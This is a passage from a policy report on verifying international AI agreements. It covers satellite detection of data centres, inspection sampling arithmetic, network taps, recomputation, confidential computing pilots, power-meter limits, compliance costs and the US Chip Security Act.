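The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google site in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers and calculated a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what a permit implied. The method can also produce large errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, researchers misidentified the type of cooling and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

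The same approach works in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* combines satellite images with company statements and chip data to estimate that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of power for computing and about 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is roughly 2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, while Colossus 2 needs less than 1. An inspector who knew only a site's power could therefore misjudge its compute by more than a factor of two. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz similarly argued in 2024 that images reveal little about the number or type of chips. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* acknowledges that cameras cannot see the chips, but reports two case studies in which images exposed differences between what companies had announced and built.

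Satellite images become unreliable for finding sites below about 10 megawatts, which is enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten take this figure from a test of a program that identifies data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it, the largest being 3.2 megawatts. This is a tiny sample from one study, and a government might do better. But there is a convincing explanation for why smaller sites are harder to spot. A site with 10,000 H100s needs cooling equipment that looks too large for its building. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of equipment as a hospital or hotel, and 100 fit in a shipping container with nothing distinctive on the outside.

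Sites above 10 megawatts may also go undiscovered. Epoch AI warns that it may be missing many sites below 100 megawatts, and some standard Amazon buildings hold tens of thousands of AI chips without obvious cooling equipment outside. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that a state that tried hard could hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult.

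Electricity records provide a separate check, because data centres, unlike most offices, draw a lot of power day and night. Some factories, cold stores and cryptocurrency mines do too, so an electricity supplier would notice a 10-megawatt site but couldn't tell from the load alone that it was running AI. A 100-kilowatt site would look like a great many ordinary businesses. A government that was cheating could also stop the supplier from sharing its records.

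### Whistleblowers and intelligence

The people who order the chips, install them or write the software could report a site that looks ordinary from above. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest protecting and paying these whistleblowers, as the US financial regulator does. Its whistleblowers can receive 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Three people who exposed the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch shared $83 million. An AI agreement would need someone to fund such rewards, and an engineer in an authoritarian state would risk much more than a job. Wasil and colleagues also mention regular interviews with staff, which would let people speak without having to seek out an inspector.

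Banks could report unusual purchases of AI hardware, as they already report suspected money laundering, and intelligence agencies could use intercepted messages and human sources. Nobody outside these agencies knows how small a site they could find. A government that learned of a secret data centre from a spy might also be unable to show its evidence without exposing the spy, and the accused state could deny the charge. Such intelligence might therefore be more useful for deciding where to request an inspection than for proving a violation.

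These methods work best together, because one may detect a site that another misses. All of them are less effective on smaller sites, which need less power, less money and fewer people.

### What a falling threshold would mean for small firms and laboratories

Whether a 10-megawatt detection threshold is low enough depends on the limits inspectors must enforce. A hidden site with 10,000 chips, each sustaining 10^15 useful operations a second, would need more than three years to complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP, which would give inspectors time to learn of it. The same site could reach the 10^24 FLOP limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty in about 28 hours. The treaty also limits unmonitored clusters to 16 H100-equivalents, about 1/600 the size of the smallest sites that satellites can reliably identify.

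Governments would still be tempted to lower their thresholds as algorithms improved, which would greatly increase the number of places to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. The second range covers only buildings that their owners call data centres, so it would leave out a university department or start-up with a few racks of chips in a basement.

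If only large holdings of chips had to be declared, a small laboratory might never deal with inspectors. With a lower threshold, it would have to register its chips, report any it sold and perhaps let inspectors into its server room. It could avoid some of this by renting compute from a monitored data centre, but it would then lose control over the machines and have to run its experiments under the provider's rules. Compliance would also be harder to staff at a laboratory with 20 chips, which might have to assign the work to a doctoral student, than at a company with 100,000, which can employ a compliance department.

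Under a lower threshold, honest laboratories would declare their chips and accept the paperwork, but the few that intended to cheat would be the hardest to find. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that tracking and monitoring would still work at lower thresholds, though they would cost more, but that the search for hidden sites would fail. Lowering the threshold could therefore raise costs for small developers while adding little confidence that nobody was cheating. This is a strong reason to keep thresholds high for as long as that is safe enough.

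### How much certainty is enough?

No search can prove that a country has no hidden chips, so governments have to decide how much doubt to accept. The United States and the Soviet Union faced the same decision when they tried to ban all nuclear tests. Instruments could detect explosions in the air or under water from far away, but could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. Inspectors would have had to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors, and the two sides argued about how many visits to allow each year.

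In August 1960 the United States suggested 20 inspections and the Soviet Union proposed three, according to a chronology in TIME. By February 1963 the United States had come down to seven, while the Soviet Union would accept only two or three. Better instruments had strengthened the case for fewer inspections, and The Harvard Crimson reported in March that recent advances made the American position look unwarranted. President Kennedy's own officials disagreed about how many were necessary, according to the *Summary of Print Volume VII* from the US State Department's Office of the Historian.

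A simple example shows why science could not settle the number of inspections. Suppose instruments record 50 suspicious tremors in a year, one of them is a secret test, and inspectors choose which to visit at random. Three visits would have a 6% chance of finding the test, and seven would have a 14% chance. Real inspectors would choose more carefully, but there is still no clear threshold between three and seven. Whether 6% is enough depends on how much a cheating government fears being caught and how much harm a single secret test would do.

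The two sides also disagreed about inspection itself. A history from SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, explains that the Americans saw a promise to disarm without adequate control as an empty gesture. The Soviets considered inspection before disarmament to be espionage. Western governments also worried that weak checks in this treaty would set a bad precedent for later ones, according to ADST (2016), an American archive of diplomatic history.

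On July 15, 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev withdrew the offer of inspections, and the negotiators turned to a narrower ban that their governments could check from a distance. The treaty they signed that summer banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that leaving out underground tests removed the need for on-site inspections.

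Daley uses this episode and Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of verification to argue that "adequate" verification is partly a political settlement. Technical evidence about what instruments can detect limits the reasonable answers, but politicians decide how much of the remaining risk to accept. Gallagher follows the American debate from Eisenhower to Clinton and finds that the dominant assumptions about verification made stable agreements harder to reach. *The politics of verification* (1993), an article on later negotiations, accuses opponents of a test ban of exaggerating the uncertainties in American monitoring. It argues that the main obstacle was several administrations' unwillingness to face the real question, not the difficulty of verification.

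AI negotiators would have to set their own figures for how large a secret training run inspectors must be able to detect, how reliably, and how soon. Opponents could point to any data centre that might escape notice and call the agreement unverifiable. Some of these objections would be right. At a threshold of 16 chips, for example, inspectors could not find every violation.

Daley suggests that the two countries test detection methods together before their negotiating positions harden. An international group of scientists did this for nuclear tests, and over two decades it developed ideas that were later used in the verification system for a comprehensive ban. AI is moving too fast for such a long process, so Daley proposes short rounds of testing, with results that both sides can revise. Such tests could show, for example, how often inspectors find a 5-megawatt site, but each government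 would still have to decide whether that was often enough.

If governments could not agree on inspections, they could follow the compromise of 1963 and limit an AI agreement to data centres large enough to see from space. This would exempt small laboratories, but also anyone who could do something dangerous with a few thousand chips.

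## How could inspectors check AI work without learning trade secrets?

Once inspectors find a data centre, they still need to know whether its chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. They could find out by reading the developer's code and examining its model, but few developers would agree to that, and few governments would want a rival's inspectors to do it.

Researchers have designed a procedure for checking AI work without revealing trade secrets to inspectors. The developer keeps its data and gives the inspectors only short codes calculated from it. The inspectors later choose a few codes at random, and computers in a guarded room check the data behind them. Only a pass or fail result leaves the room. Engineers have built and tested some of the parts, but there is no public record of anyone running the whole procedure in a large data centre.

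### One check from beginning to end

Suppose a company has declared a data centre and promised to use it only to serve one approved model to customers. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, gives this kind of promise as an example of what verification tools might support. The steps below mostly follow *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft written to invite corrections from other specialists.

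The company begins by committing to its model and code. It runs each file through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. In practice, nobody can reconstruct the file from its hash or find another file with the same hash. The company sends the hashes to the inspectors, who learn nothing from them about how the model works, but the company can't later present a different model as the one it declared.

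A commitment stops the company from changing its account later, but that account may have been false from the start, so the inspectors also need a record of what happened in the data centre. A network tap, a device on the cables that connect the chips to the outside world, copies all the traffic, including customers' questions and the model's answers. It hashes the traffic in small batches and sends the inspectors only the hashes. The company stores the original traffic and keeps a list of what each group of hashes represents, such as an answer to a particular request or a file download.

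Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random. The company must bring the matching data into a guarded room, where the computers have no outside connection except a few monitored cables. If the data is missing or gives a different hash, the company fails immediately. Otherwise, the computers run the customer's question through the approved model with the same settings and compare the new answer with the recorded one. A match is strong evidence that the company used the approved model. Another program can then look for forbidden uses.

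Each side has its own computer in the room, and both computers run the whole check. Nothing leaves the room unless their results agree. The result is usually a pass. After a fail, the inspectors may also learn which hashes were suspicious, so they know what to ask about.

A pass or fail result is one bit of information, so 300 checks reveal at most 300 bits, while a one-terabyte model contains 8 trillion. But a single bit can still reveal a valuable secret, such as whether a company uses a particular training method, so the two sides have to agree beforehand on the programs that will run in the room. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that this is safer than sending human inspectors, because both sides can examine every byte of a program but can't control what an inspector remembers.

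The inspectors may also have secrets to protect. A test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon might itself contain dangerous information, and a developer who had seen the questions could train the model to pass. The guarded room would therefore have to keep the developer from seeing the test questions and the inspectors from seeing the model.

A failed check doesn't prove that the company cheated. Cosmic rays occasionally change a bit in a computer's memory, and checking software makes mistakes. But a company could also pass off cheating as a malfunction. The working draft calls for an agreed series of steps in which the company discloses more each time, until the two sides can tell an error from a deception. It doesn't specify the steps, which may be harder to negotiate than the technology because each one would expose more of the company's secrets.

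### How many records would inspectors need to check?

Inspectors can rely on a small random sample, and the arithmetic is the same as for requesting chips from their owners. If a share *f* of the records is false and inspectors check *m* records at random, then

chance of finding at least one false record = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*m*

If 1% of the records are false and inspectors check 300 at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. This chance is almost the same whether there are a million records or a billion. For a 95% chance, inspectors need about 3/*f* checks, where *f* is the fraction of records that are false. That means 30 checks if a tenth of the records are false and 3,000 if one in a thousand is. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, give a similar example, in which 3,200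 checks have a 96% chance of exposing a company that misreports 0.1% of its records.

These figures assume that the company can't predict which records the inspectors will choose and that the records cover everything the chips did. No amount of sampling would find work that was never recorded.

The formula also assumes that each check is perfect. If a check detects a false record only half the time, the chance of success in the first example falls from 95% to 78%. Technical faults can also make honest records fail. If this happens to one honest record in a thousand, an entirely honest company has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 300 checks, and a 95% chance in 3,000. Inspectors who want to catch rarer cheating therefore need more reliable equipment as well as more checks.

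What inspectors count as a record also matters. A secret training job might use 1% of a data centre's computing time but appear as a single entry among millions of customer requests, so 300 checks of those entries would almost certainly miss it. Inspectors could avoid this by sampling computing time instead, which would give each check a 1% chance of finding the job.

Repeated sampling makes cheating harder to sustain. With 300 checks a month, a company that falsified 0.1% of its records would have a 26% chance of discovery in the first month and a 97% chance within a year. The working draft uses this to argue that inspectors don't need perfect security against a state that wants to cheat secretly. Such a state should hold back if

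chance of detection × cost of getting caught > expected gain from cheating

This reasoning is weaker for a breakout, because a state that expected a decisive lead might accept a high risk of discovery, and a year could easily be longer than the time available to respond.

### Who would build the network tap?

The company would worry that a tap built by the inspectors' country was sending out more than hashes, while the inspectors would worry that one built by the company's country was sending false hashes. Cankaya and colleagues designed a gateway that doesn't require a processor both sides trust. The inspectors' processor calculates the hashes and sends them out as light along an optical fibre. A splitter, which can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together, gives the company an identical copy of the light. The company checks this copy against hashes it calculates from its own data,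 to confirm that nothing else has left. Both sides can inspect the splitter far more easily than a chip because it has no software.

Someone could also hide messages in the unused parts of data packets or in the timing of packets. To prevent this, the gateway overwrites the unused parts and releases packets on a fixed schedule. Some of the replacement values have to be random, and neither side should control them. So each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two.

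So far, this design exists only on paper and in a small simulation, which handled about 39 million bits per second. A typical connection at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. Cankaya and colleagues argue that specialised hardware could reach that speed, since financial regulators and military networks already use similar components. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

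They also estimate how much information could still leak out. Recomputation has to tolerate small differences in a model's answers, and a cheater could hide information in those differences. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak about 40 million bits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This assumes the cluster runs at full capacity and the cheater controls all its answers. It is by far the largest gap they identify, and closing it depends on making the answers reproducible.

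The gateway is meant to catch the results of secret work as they leave the data centre, so inspectors need a separate check for work that stays inside. Guards and sensors are also needed to make sure there is no other way out. Inference is easier to monitor than training because a tap around a group of a few hundred chips can record the questions and answers. A large training run connects many more chips, which exchange far more data with each other, so inspectors might find it easier to check a promise to do no training at all than a promise to train only in approved ways.

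### Repeating the calculation

The same model can give slightly different answers to the same question even when nobody has changed anything. Chips round numbers as they calculate, and adding numbers in a different order can change the rounding. The order may depend on how many other customers' requests the chip is processing. These tiny differences occasionally lead the model to choose a different word, and the rest of the answer may then change too.

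Developers can largely prevent recomputed answers from differing from the originals by recording the software version, the random settings and which requests the chip processed together. Many systems already repeat an answer exactly when the hardware and conditions are the same. Cankaya and colleagues note that in April 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published software that makes one of its leading models do this, apparently with little loss of speed. Recomputation therefore looks much more practical for inference than it did a few years ago. For training, inspectors would repeat a few steps from a saved copy of the model.

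Repeating the work takes powerful AI chips, and each side may distrust chips that the other has made. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes pairing the powerful chip with a much simpler computer that one side trusts. The simple computer sends the chip the question but not the recorded answer, then compares the chip's answer with the recorded one. Even a sabotaged chip could not fake a match, because it would not have the recorded answer. Each side would have its own pair.

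Zero-knowledge proofs may eventually offer an alternative. A company could use one to show that it had done a calculation correctly without revealing the data or having anyone repeat the work. Producing such a proof has usually taken many orders of magnitude longer than the calculation. Researchers have narrowed the gap in the past two years, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers. The summary describes real-time proofs for frontier models as increasingly plausible in the coming years.

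### Where would the guarded room be?

*Verification for International AI Governance* proposes a neutral data centre that both countries would oversee. Each country's developers would bring the data inspectors asked to check, and the hashes would show whether it was the original. The working draft instead proposes a guarded room inside each monitored data centre, so that confidential data would never leave the site, even encrypted.

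A single neutral site would be easier for both countries to guard and equip, but storing many companies' most valuable files there would make it a very attractive target for spies. Separate rooms at each company's site would avoid this, but inspectors would have to secure each one on the territory of the country they were checking. A room at its own site seems preferable for a company worried about theft, while inspectors worried about tampering seem better served by the neutral site.

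Neither kind of facility exists yet. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says engineers still have to build infrastructure, including small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure.

### Confidential computing and the first tests

Some commercial chips can already keep two parties' secrets from each other. In confidential computing, the hardware creates a protected area, called an enclave, that even the machine's owner should be unable to read. The hardware also signs a statement identifying the program running there. Nvidia's H100 was the first AI chip of its type to support this.

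In 2024 OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tested the method with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the deliberately small experiment. The old public model GPT-2 stood in for one of Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret test. A researcher wrote the test program using fake data, and both organisations reviewed and approved it. The encrypted model and test then went to an H100 enclave in Microsoft's cloud, which ran the program and returned the result.

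Agreeing on the program and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent almost all the rest reading and approving the program, so inspectors who wanted to make thousands of checks would need standard programs that both sides had approved in advance. The experiment also let the researcher see the model's architecture, which would be a serious problem if the model were secret.

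A test with real secrets followed in August 2026. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the auditing institute AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute each tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished questions. The testers never saw the model's weights, and Google never saw the questions or the answers. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, present this method mainly as a way to stop models from learning the questions before a test. The trial also shows that a company can let outsiders test a commercial model without either side revealing its secrets.

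An international agreement would need more than this. The enclaves ran in Google's own cloud, which may suit cooperating partners but would probably not satisfy a rival government. Inspectors would also have to confirm that the company later used the same model they had tested. According to AViD's summary, this is technically feasible with current methods, and Anthropic has promised to develop a prototype that ties a model's answers to a particular set of weights.

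Specialists disagree about how ready confidential computing is. Harack says governments and companies could apply the approach from the 2024 experiment at scale now and that it is probably good enough for commercial models, but he warns against relying on it to keep state secrets from a country such as the United States or China. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that current versions are typically impractical for running the largest models at scale, offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks and require trust in the chip's manufacturer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also concludes that using enclaves to verify AI work for governance still requires research and development. The evidence so far supports Harack's view for tests between organisations that broadly trust each other, but not for verification between rivals.

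### Could the chips do the checking?

Manufacturers could build verification into future chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on this idea, describe a security processor that would sit with each AI chip inside a tamper-resistant case. The processor could give evidence of what the chip had done, or block work that broke the rules. Baker and colleagues think security features in the chip could ultimately leave the smallest margin of error, because they can record the chip's activity directly.

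Rival countries would first have to trust the security processor. The device could include two, each designed and made by a different group of countries, and lock if their results differ. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this might raise the extra cost from, say, 5% of the chip's cost to 10%. Inspectors would also watch the factories and examine some finished devices in detail. If they examined one in every thousand devices, they would have a 63% chance of picking at least one from a batch of 1,000 sabotaged devices.

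The working draft strongly recommends putting less effort into this approach. It argues that nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronic systems that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Someone can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon without altering its visible layout, which would be very hard to detect even with an electron microscope. Aarne and Petrie's case is stronger over the long term, since only one of two processors has to be trustworthy. But new AI chips take years to develop, so an agreement in the near future would still need another way to monitor existing chips.

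Developers would have another reason to worry if the processor could block work as well as report it, because a foreign government, or someone who had stolen the right keys, might be able to disrupt their business. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any block.

### What can a power meter reveal?

Sampling can't find work that is missing from the records, so inspectors need a separate way to estimate how much computing the chips did in total. Every calculation uses energy, so they could attach a power meter and check whether the chips used more than the declared work would require. The meter's readings are too coarse to reveal much about a company's methods.

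However, the energy needed for one operation varies with the precision of the numbers, the data and the chip's settings. In experiments on Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip, the most energy-intensive operations used about 25 times as much energy as the least intensive. The same amount of electricity could therefore represent very different amounts of computation.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much a cheater could hide:

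hidden share = most hidden work the meter can't rule out ÷ the chip's full capacity for the declared type of work

The share can exceed 1 because the hidden work may use less precise numbers, which the chip can process faster. The table shows the calculated upper limit as inspectors gain information or make further assumptions. Each row keeps the conditions from the rows above it.

| What inspectors know or assume | Upper limit on the hidden share |
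|---|---|
| Power use, and the precision of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, measured by repeating it on their own chips | 0.34 |
| Hidden work uses at least as much energy per operation as two measured AI workloads | 0.071 |
| The chip's background power use stays within the range for a chip in active use | 0.059 |

The first result means that a meter alone might miss more work than the chip could do at full capacity on declared work. This calculation is deliberately pessimistic because it combines several conditions that a cheater might be unable to achieve together. But when the researchers tried to deceive the test, they hid work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity. The true worst case for a meter alone therefore lies between 41% and 116% of capacity.

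Inspectors can't yet achieve the much better result in the last row. To benefit from repeating the declared work, they need to know the chip's operating speed, and no method of measuring it independently is ready for use. Without that measurement, the limit stays at about 1. The third row also assumes something about what the cheater is doing, which inspectors may be unable to confirm.

Suppose the same shares applied to a data centre with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. With a hidden share of 0.059, a secret run of 10^27 FLOP would take a little over five years, but one of 10^24 FLOP would take about two days. So even under the most favourable conditions, a power meter could help enforce a high compute threshold but not the low limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. This is only an illustration, because Kimpson and colleagues measured individual chips and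 didn't extend their calculation to whole facilities. They also used one chip model and read its built-in energy counter, while inspectors would need an external meter.

Other measurements may improve these results. For example, an antenna near the chips might reveal their operating speed, and network taps could show whether the traffic matched the declared work. Kimpson and colleagues conclude that inspectors should combine power readings with other evidence.

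### Pilots under way

Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It is also working on power analysis and on ways to wipe a computer's memory after a check.

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a pilot that focuses more on attacking the verification system. Lucid, a start-up, is equipping two servers with eight H100s each at a government-funded research institute, where the servers will also do ordinary work. The system will check where the chips are, how people are using them and which model they are running. The institute's security specialists will then try to defeat it. They choose the tests without showing Lucid the plan, and the results will be public even if the system fails.

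Lucid's targets for the 18-month project include estimating computation from power use to within 10% of benchmark results, and detecting when someone moves the chips or sends more network traffic than the rules allow. But the A100 study suggests that an estimate can be accurate when operators are honest and still miss a great deal of deliberate cheating, so the attacks will be more informative than the benchmark.

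Lucid Computing says this will not be a system fit for a treaty. A frontier data centre can have thousands of times as many chips, and nobody has worked out how to install and check so many devices. Lucid also cites Amodo's assessment of the field, which found good progress on the algorithms for recomputation. It found that work was not on track to secure the computers that do the recomputation, confirm that taps are correctly installed or protect the site. Systematic attempts to defeat recomputation had not begun.

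### What works now, and what will take years?

Two large studies from July 2025 reached conclusions that sound different but are compatible. In one, Baker and colleagues reviewed earlier research and interviewed 18 experts about monitoring projects that use thousands of chips for several months. They describe six largely independent ways to check compliance: security features in chips, network taps, power meters and similar sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Governments could start using the last three with relatively little preparation. The three technical methods could probably be evaded until engineers made substantial progress on them.

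*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack and colleagues) judges that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing but could do so after five years of serious effort, though a few years of intense work might be enough. The study's assumptions make the problem harder, since developers can train large models across many small data centres and an agreement must cover secret government work as well as commercial AI. It rates agreements to pool resources for a shared project as already verifiable, because members can see how the project uses those resources.

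Both teams therefore expect technical verification to become possible, but neither considered it ready in 2025. They differ more on what governments could do in the meantime. Baker and colleagues see some immediate value in interviews and whistleblowers, though they warn that the results would depend on how many people were involved in a violation and how well they could lie. Harack and colleagues' "no" applies to verifying the rules as a whole, so it doesn't rule out gathering useful evidence from staff.

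Tests since then have made parts of the technical approach more credible, especially recomputation for inference and confidential testing of commercial models. They haven't shown that any complete system can withstand a determined government. The five-year timeline also depends on serious effort, so verification may not be ready by 2030.

An agreement signed in the next year or two would have to rely heavily on people, and an engineer answering an inspector's questions could reveal a valuable training method in a sentence. The guarded room would protect such secrets much better, but companies might have to accept several years of interviews before it was ready.

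## What would verification cost developers, and what might it earn them?

An inspected company pays for equipment and staff, loses some computing time, and may face extra delay and leaked secrets. These burdens are separate from those of the rule itself, such as a 60-day wait before a training run. In return for being inspected, the company might get easier access to foreign markets, or customers who trust it more.

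### Equipment, staff and lost computing time

Checking chips' locations is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that running location checks would cost at most $12.5 million a year. Even spread over only 100,000 chips, that would be $125 a chip, less than half a percent of the price of an H100. They describe on-site inspections as labour-intensive and costly, and would reserve them for high-risk exports or for sites where a cheaper check had found something odd.

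They also favour methods that companies or private auditors can carry out, because the US export control agency is short of money. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for it in 2027, which they think would still be too little. Private auditors would make inspection affordable for the government partly because the industry would pay for them.

Recomputation needs very little computing time because inspectors repeat only a small sample of the work. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips in 400 groups of 250, and inspectors repeat 300 samples a month, each covering one minute of one group's work. That is five hours of work for a single group, or about 0.002% of what the data centre does in a month. The guarded room takes up more computing capacity than the calculations. If each side needs 250 chips of its own there, the room holds 500 chips, or 0.5% of the total, and they are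 idle most of the time.

A slowdown would reduce computing capacity much more, since it affects every chip all the time. If monitoring slowed the whole data centre by 5%, the company would lose the equivalent of 5,000 chips, ten times what the guarded room ties up. DeepSeek's software for repeatable answers apparently reduces speed only slightly, which is encouraging for inference. The network gateway that would hash the traffic has run only in a small simulation, so its effect on a real data centre is unknown.

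The cost of new hardware could vary widely depending on whether inspectors can use the chips a company already has. According to Baker and colleagues, engineers could fit some network taps and sensors to existing chips, but the strongest taps would need redesigned equipment around the chip. Verification that relies on the chip's own security features might require replacing insecure chips. At 2025 prices, 100,000 new H100s would cost about $3 billion. Adding a security processor to each new chip would be cheaper. Aarne and Petrie suggested this would cost 5% to 10% as much as the chip itself, which would add roughly $150 million to $300 million to the same purchase.

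Facility security and staff are harder to price. Baker and colleagues' summary lists separate trusted clusters, sensors and installation among the expenses, but gives no prices. Delay is even harder to price, because OpenMined's small 2024 test, which took 28 minutes, is a poor guide to how long two rival governments would need to approve a program.

### An illustrative budget

A simple formula shows which of these costs matter most:

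annual cost of checking = compute bill × share lost to checks + fixed costs + months of delay × value of a month

The table applies it to an imaginary company with 100,000 chips. Every figure is an illustrative assumption. The compute bill of $2 billion a year is about $2.30 per chip per hour.

| Cost | Assumption | Amount per year |
|---|---|---|
| Lost computing | 2% of a $2 billion compute bill | $40 million |
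| Fixed costs | Guarded room, taps, guards, lawyers and compliance staff | $30 million |
| Delay | One month, worth $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | | $270 million |

Delay makes up about three quarters of the total. Even an 11-day delay would cost as much as the other two items combined. Lost computing would cost as much as a month of delay only if checks used 10% of the company's computing. Without any delay, the total falls to $70 million, or 3.5% of the compute bill.

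The value assigned to a month of delay is the least reliable number here. It would be much smaller if rivals also had to wait, because fewer customers would leave.

Inspectors can avoid most of the delay by checking records after the work is done, as they would with recomputation, while the company keeps training and selling. Checks that must finish before a launch are expensive, and so is careless installation. Shutting the whole data centre for a week to fit the taps would waste about $38 million of computing, nearly as much as the assumed 2% loss would waste in a year.

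### The cost of exposed secrets

Secrets don't fit well into an annual budget, because a company might lose nothing for ten years and then lose its most valuable model in a day. The average loss is

expected loss per year = added chance of a leak × damage from the leak

If the theft of a model's weights would cost a company $10 billion, each percentage point that inspection added to the yearly chance of theft would cost it an average of $100 million a year. Only the increase counts, since foreign spies will try to steal the weights anyway. Nobody can estimate that increase with much confidence for an inspection system that doesn't exist yet, and a small change in it could cost more than all the equipment and staff.

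Governments also have secrets to protect. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use this to explain why arms control is rare. As Daley recounts their argument, a state needs enough access to judge whether its rival is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses to exploit in a later crisis or war. An agreement is possible only if some level of access is both informative enough for one side and safe enough for the other. Suppose one government won't trust a check of fewer than 300 records a month, and the other believes more than 200 would reveal which data centres its military uses. No number of records would satisfy both, even if both intend to comply.

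The conflict is worst where inspectors have to enter places that mix forbidden and permitted work. In an example Daley borrows from Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, missile silos are large, fixed and easy to recognise from a distance, while a fermenter may make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the building around it may be full of unrelated commercial secrets. AI data centres are somewhere in between, because they are big and visible but one cluster may serve customers, train models and analyse intelligence. Inspectors who wanted only to measure a training run might also learn how quickly a country could mobilise its chips and where its bottlenecks were.

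Daley argues that better technology can make this problem worse, even if it lets inspectors learn more from less. Software that detects a forbidden training run can also draw conclusions from data that looks harmless. A series of routine compliance reports might show how often a company runs experiments. Combined with satellite images, power use and job advertisements, the reports might show when the next model is due. The other side can also store the data and analyse it again with better AI in five years, so a cautious government has to judge each report by what a future system might extract from it.

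A government with that worry will hand over less data. Its rival is then less sure that the government is complying and asks for more access, and opponents of the agreement at home demand even more. A better monitoring system can therefore leave the two sides further from a deal.

The best answer to this is to show inspectors results instead of data, as in the guarded room. Harack thinks this could even let companies open up more than they do now. Developers generally allow outside testers only to question a model. With secure checks, they could let auditors examine training data and algorithms without handing over either. Daley also wants a protection he calls filterability, which means the inspected side should be able to confirm what the system collected, kept and passed on, without relying on a promise that inspectors will ignore everything else.

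Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but this doesn't show that a whole inspection system could resist a hostile state. No safeguard inside the system can control what intelligence agencies learn elsewhere. Inspectors could report monthly instead of hourly to hide when a company runs its experiments, but a warning might then arrive a month late.

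These checks also protect some secrets better than others. A program can test a model's weights without revealing them, but a country can't hide its number of chips from inspectors, because counting them is part of the inspectors' job. A company might therefore be satisfied with the protection even if its country's defence ministry is not.

### The Chip Security Act

The dispute in the US Congress over the Chip Security Act gives some evidence of how the chip industry reacts to checks of this kind. The Act is an export control, not an agreement between rivals, but it would use several of the same methods. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on December 9 that the House's final version of the annual defence bill contained the Act, and that Congress was on track to pass the new controls within days.

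Huizenga, the Republican congressman who sponsored the Act, set out a detailed version in June in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). The Commerce Department would have a year to require a security mechanism for every advanced data-centre chip sent abroad. The mechanism could be a regular on-site audit, a statement from a trustworthy company that it still controls all its chips, or a location check using timed signals. Chips inside the United States would be exempt.

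Under Huizenga's version, the department would first have to study the costs and recommend mechanisms that preserve US technological leadership. It could waive the requirements only if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security, and if its other export powers had failed to deal with uncontrolled foreign chips. It would have to send Congress a detailed quantitative case 30 days before any waiver. A company would be unlikely to get relief just because it found the checks expensive.

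Nvidia's main public objection has been about security. In August 2025 it argued that its chips should have neither backdoors nor kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip remotely. "There is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor", it wrote, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* made a similar argument about the original Senate bill. Customers in the United States and allied countries buy the same chips, so an attacker who broke the mechanism might locate or even disable chips in sensitive American systems.

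The June version partly answers this by stating that nothing in the Act directs the department to require kill switches, or a location check that needs physical changes to hardware. But it does not forbid such requirements. The exemption for American chips may not help much either if manufacturers find it easier to put the same software on every chip they sell.

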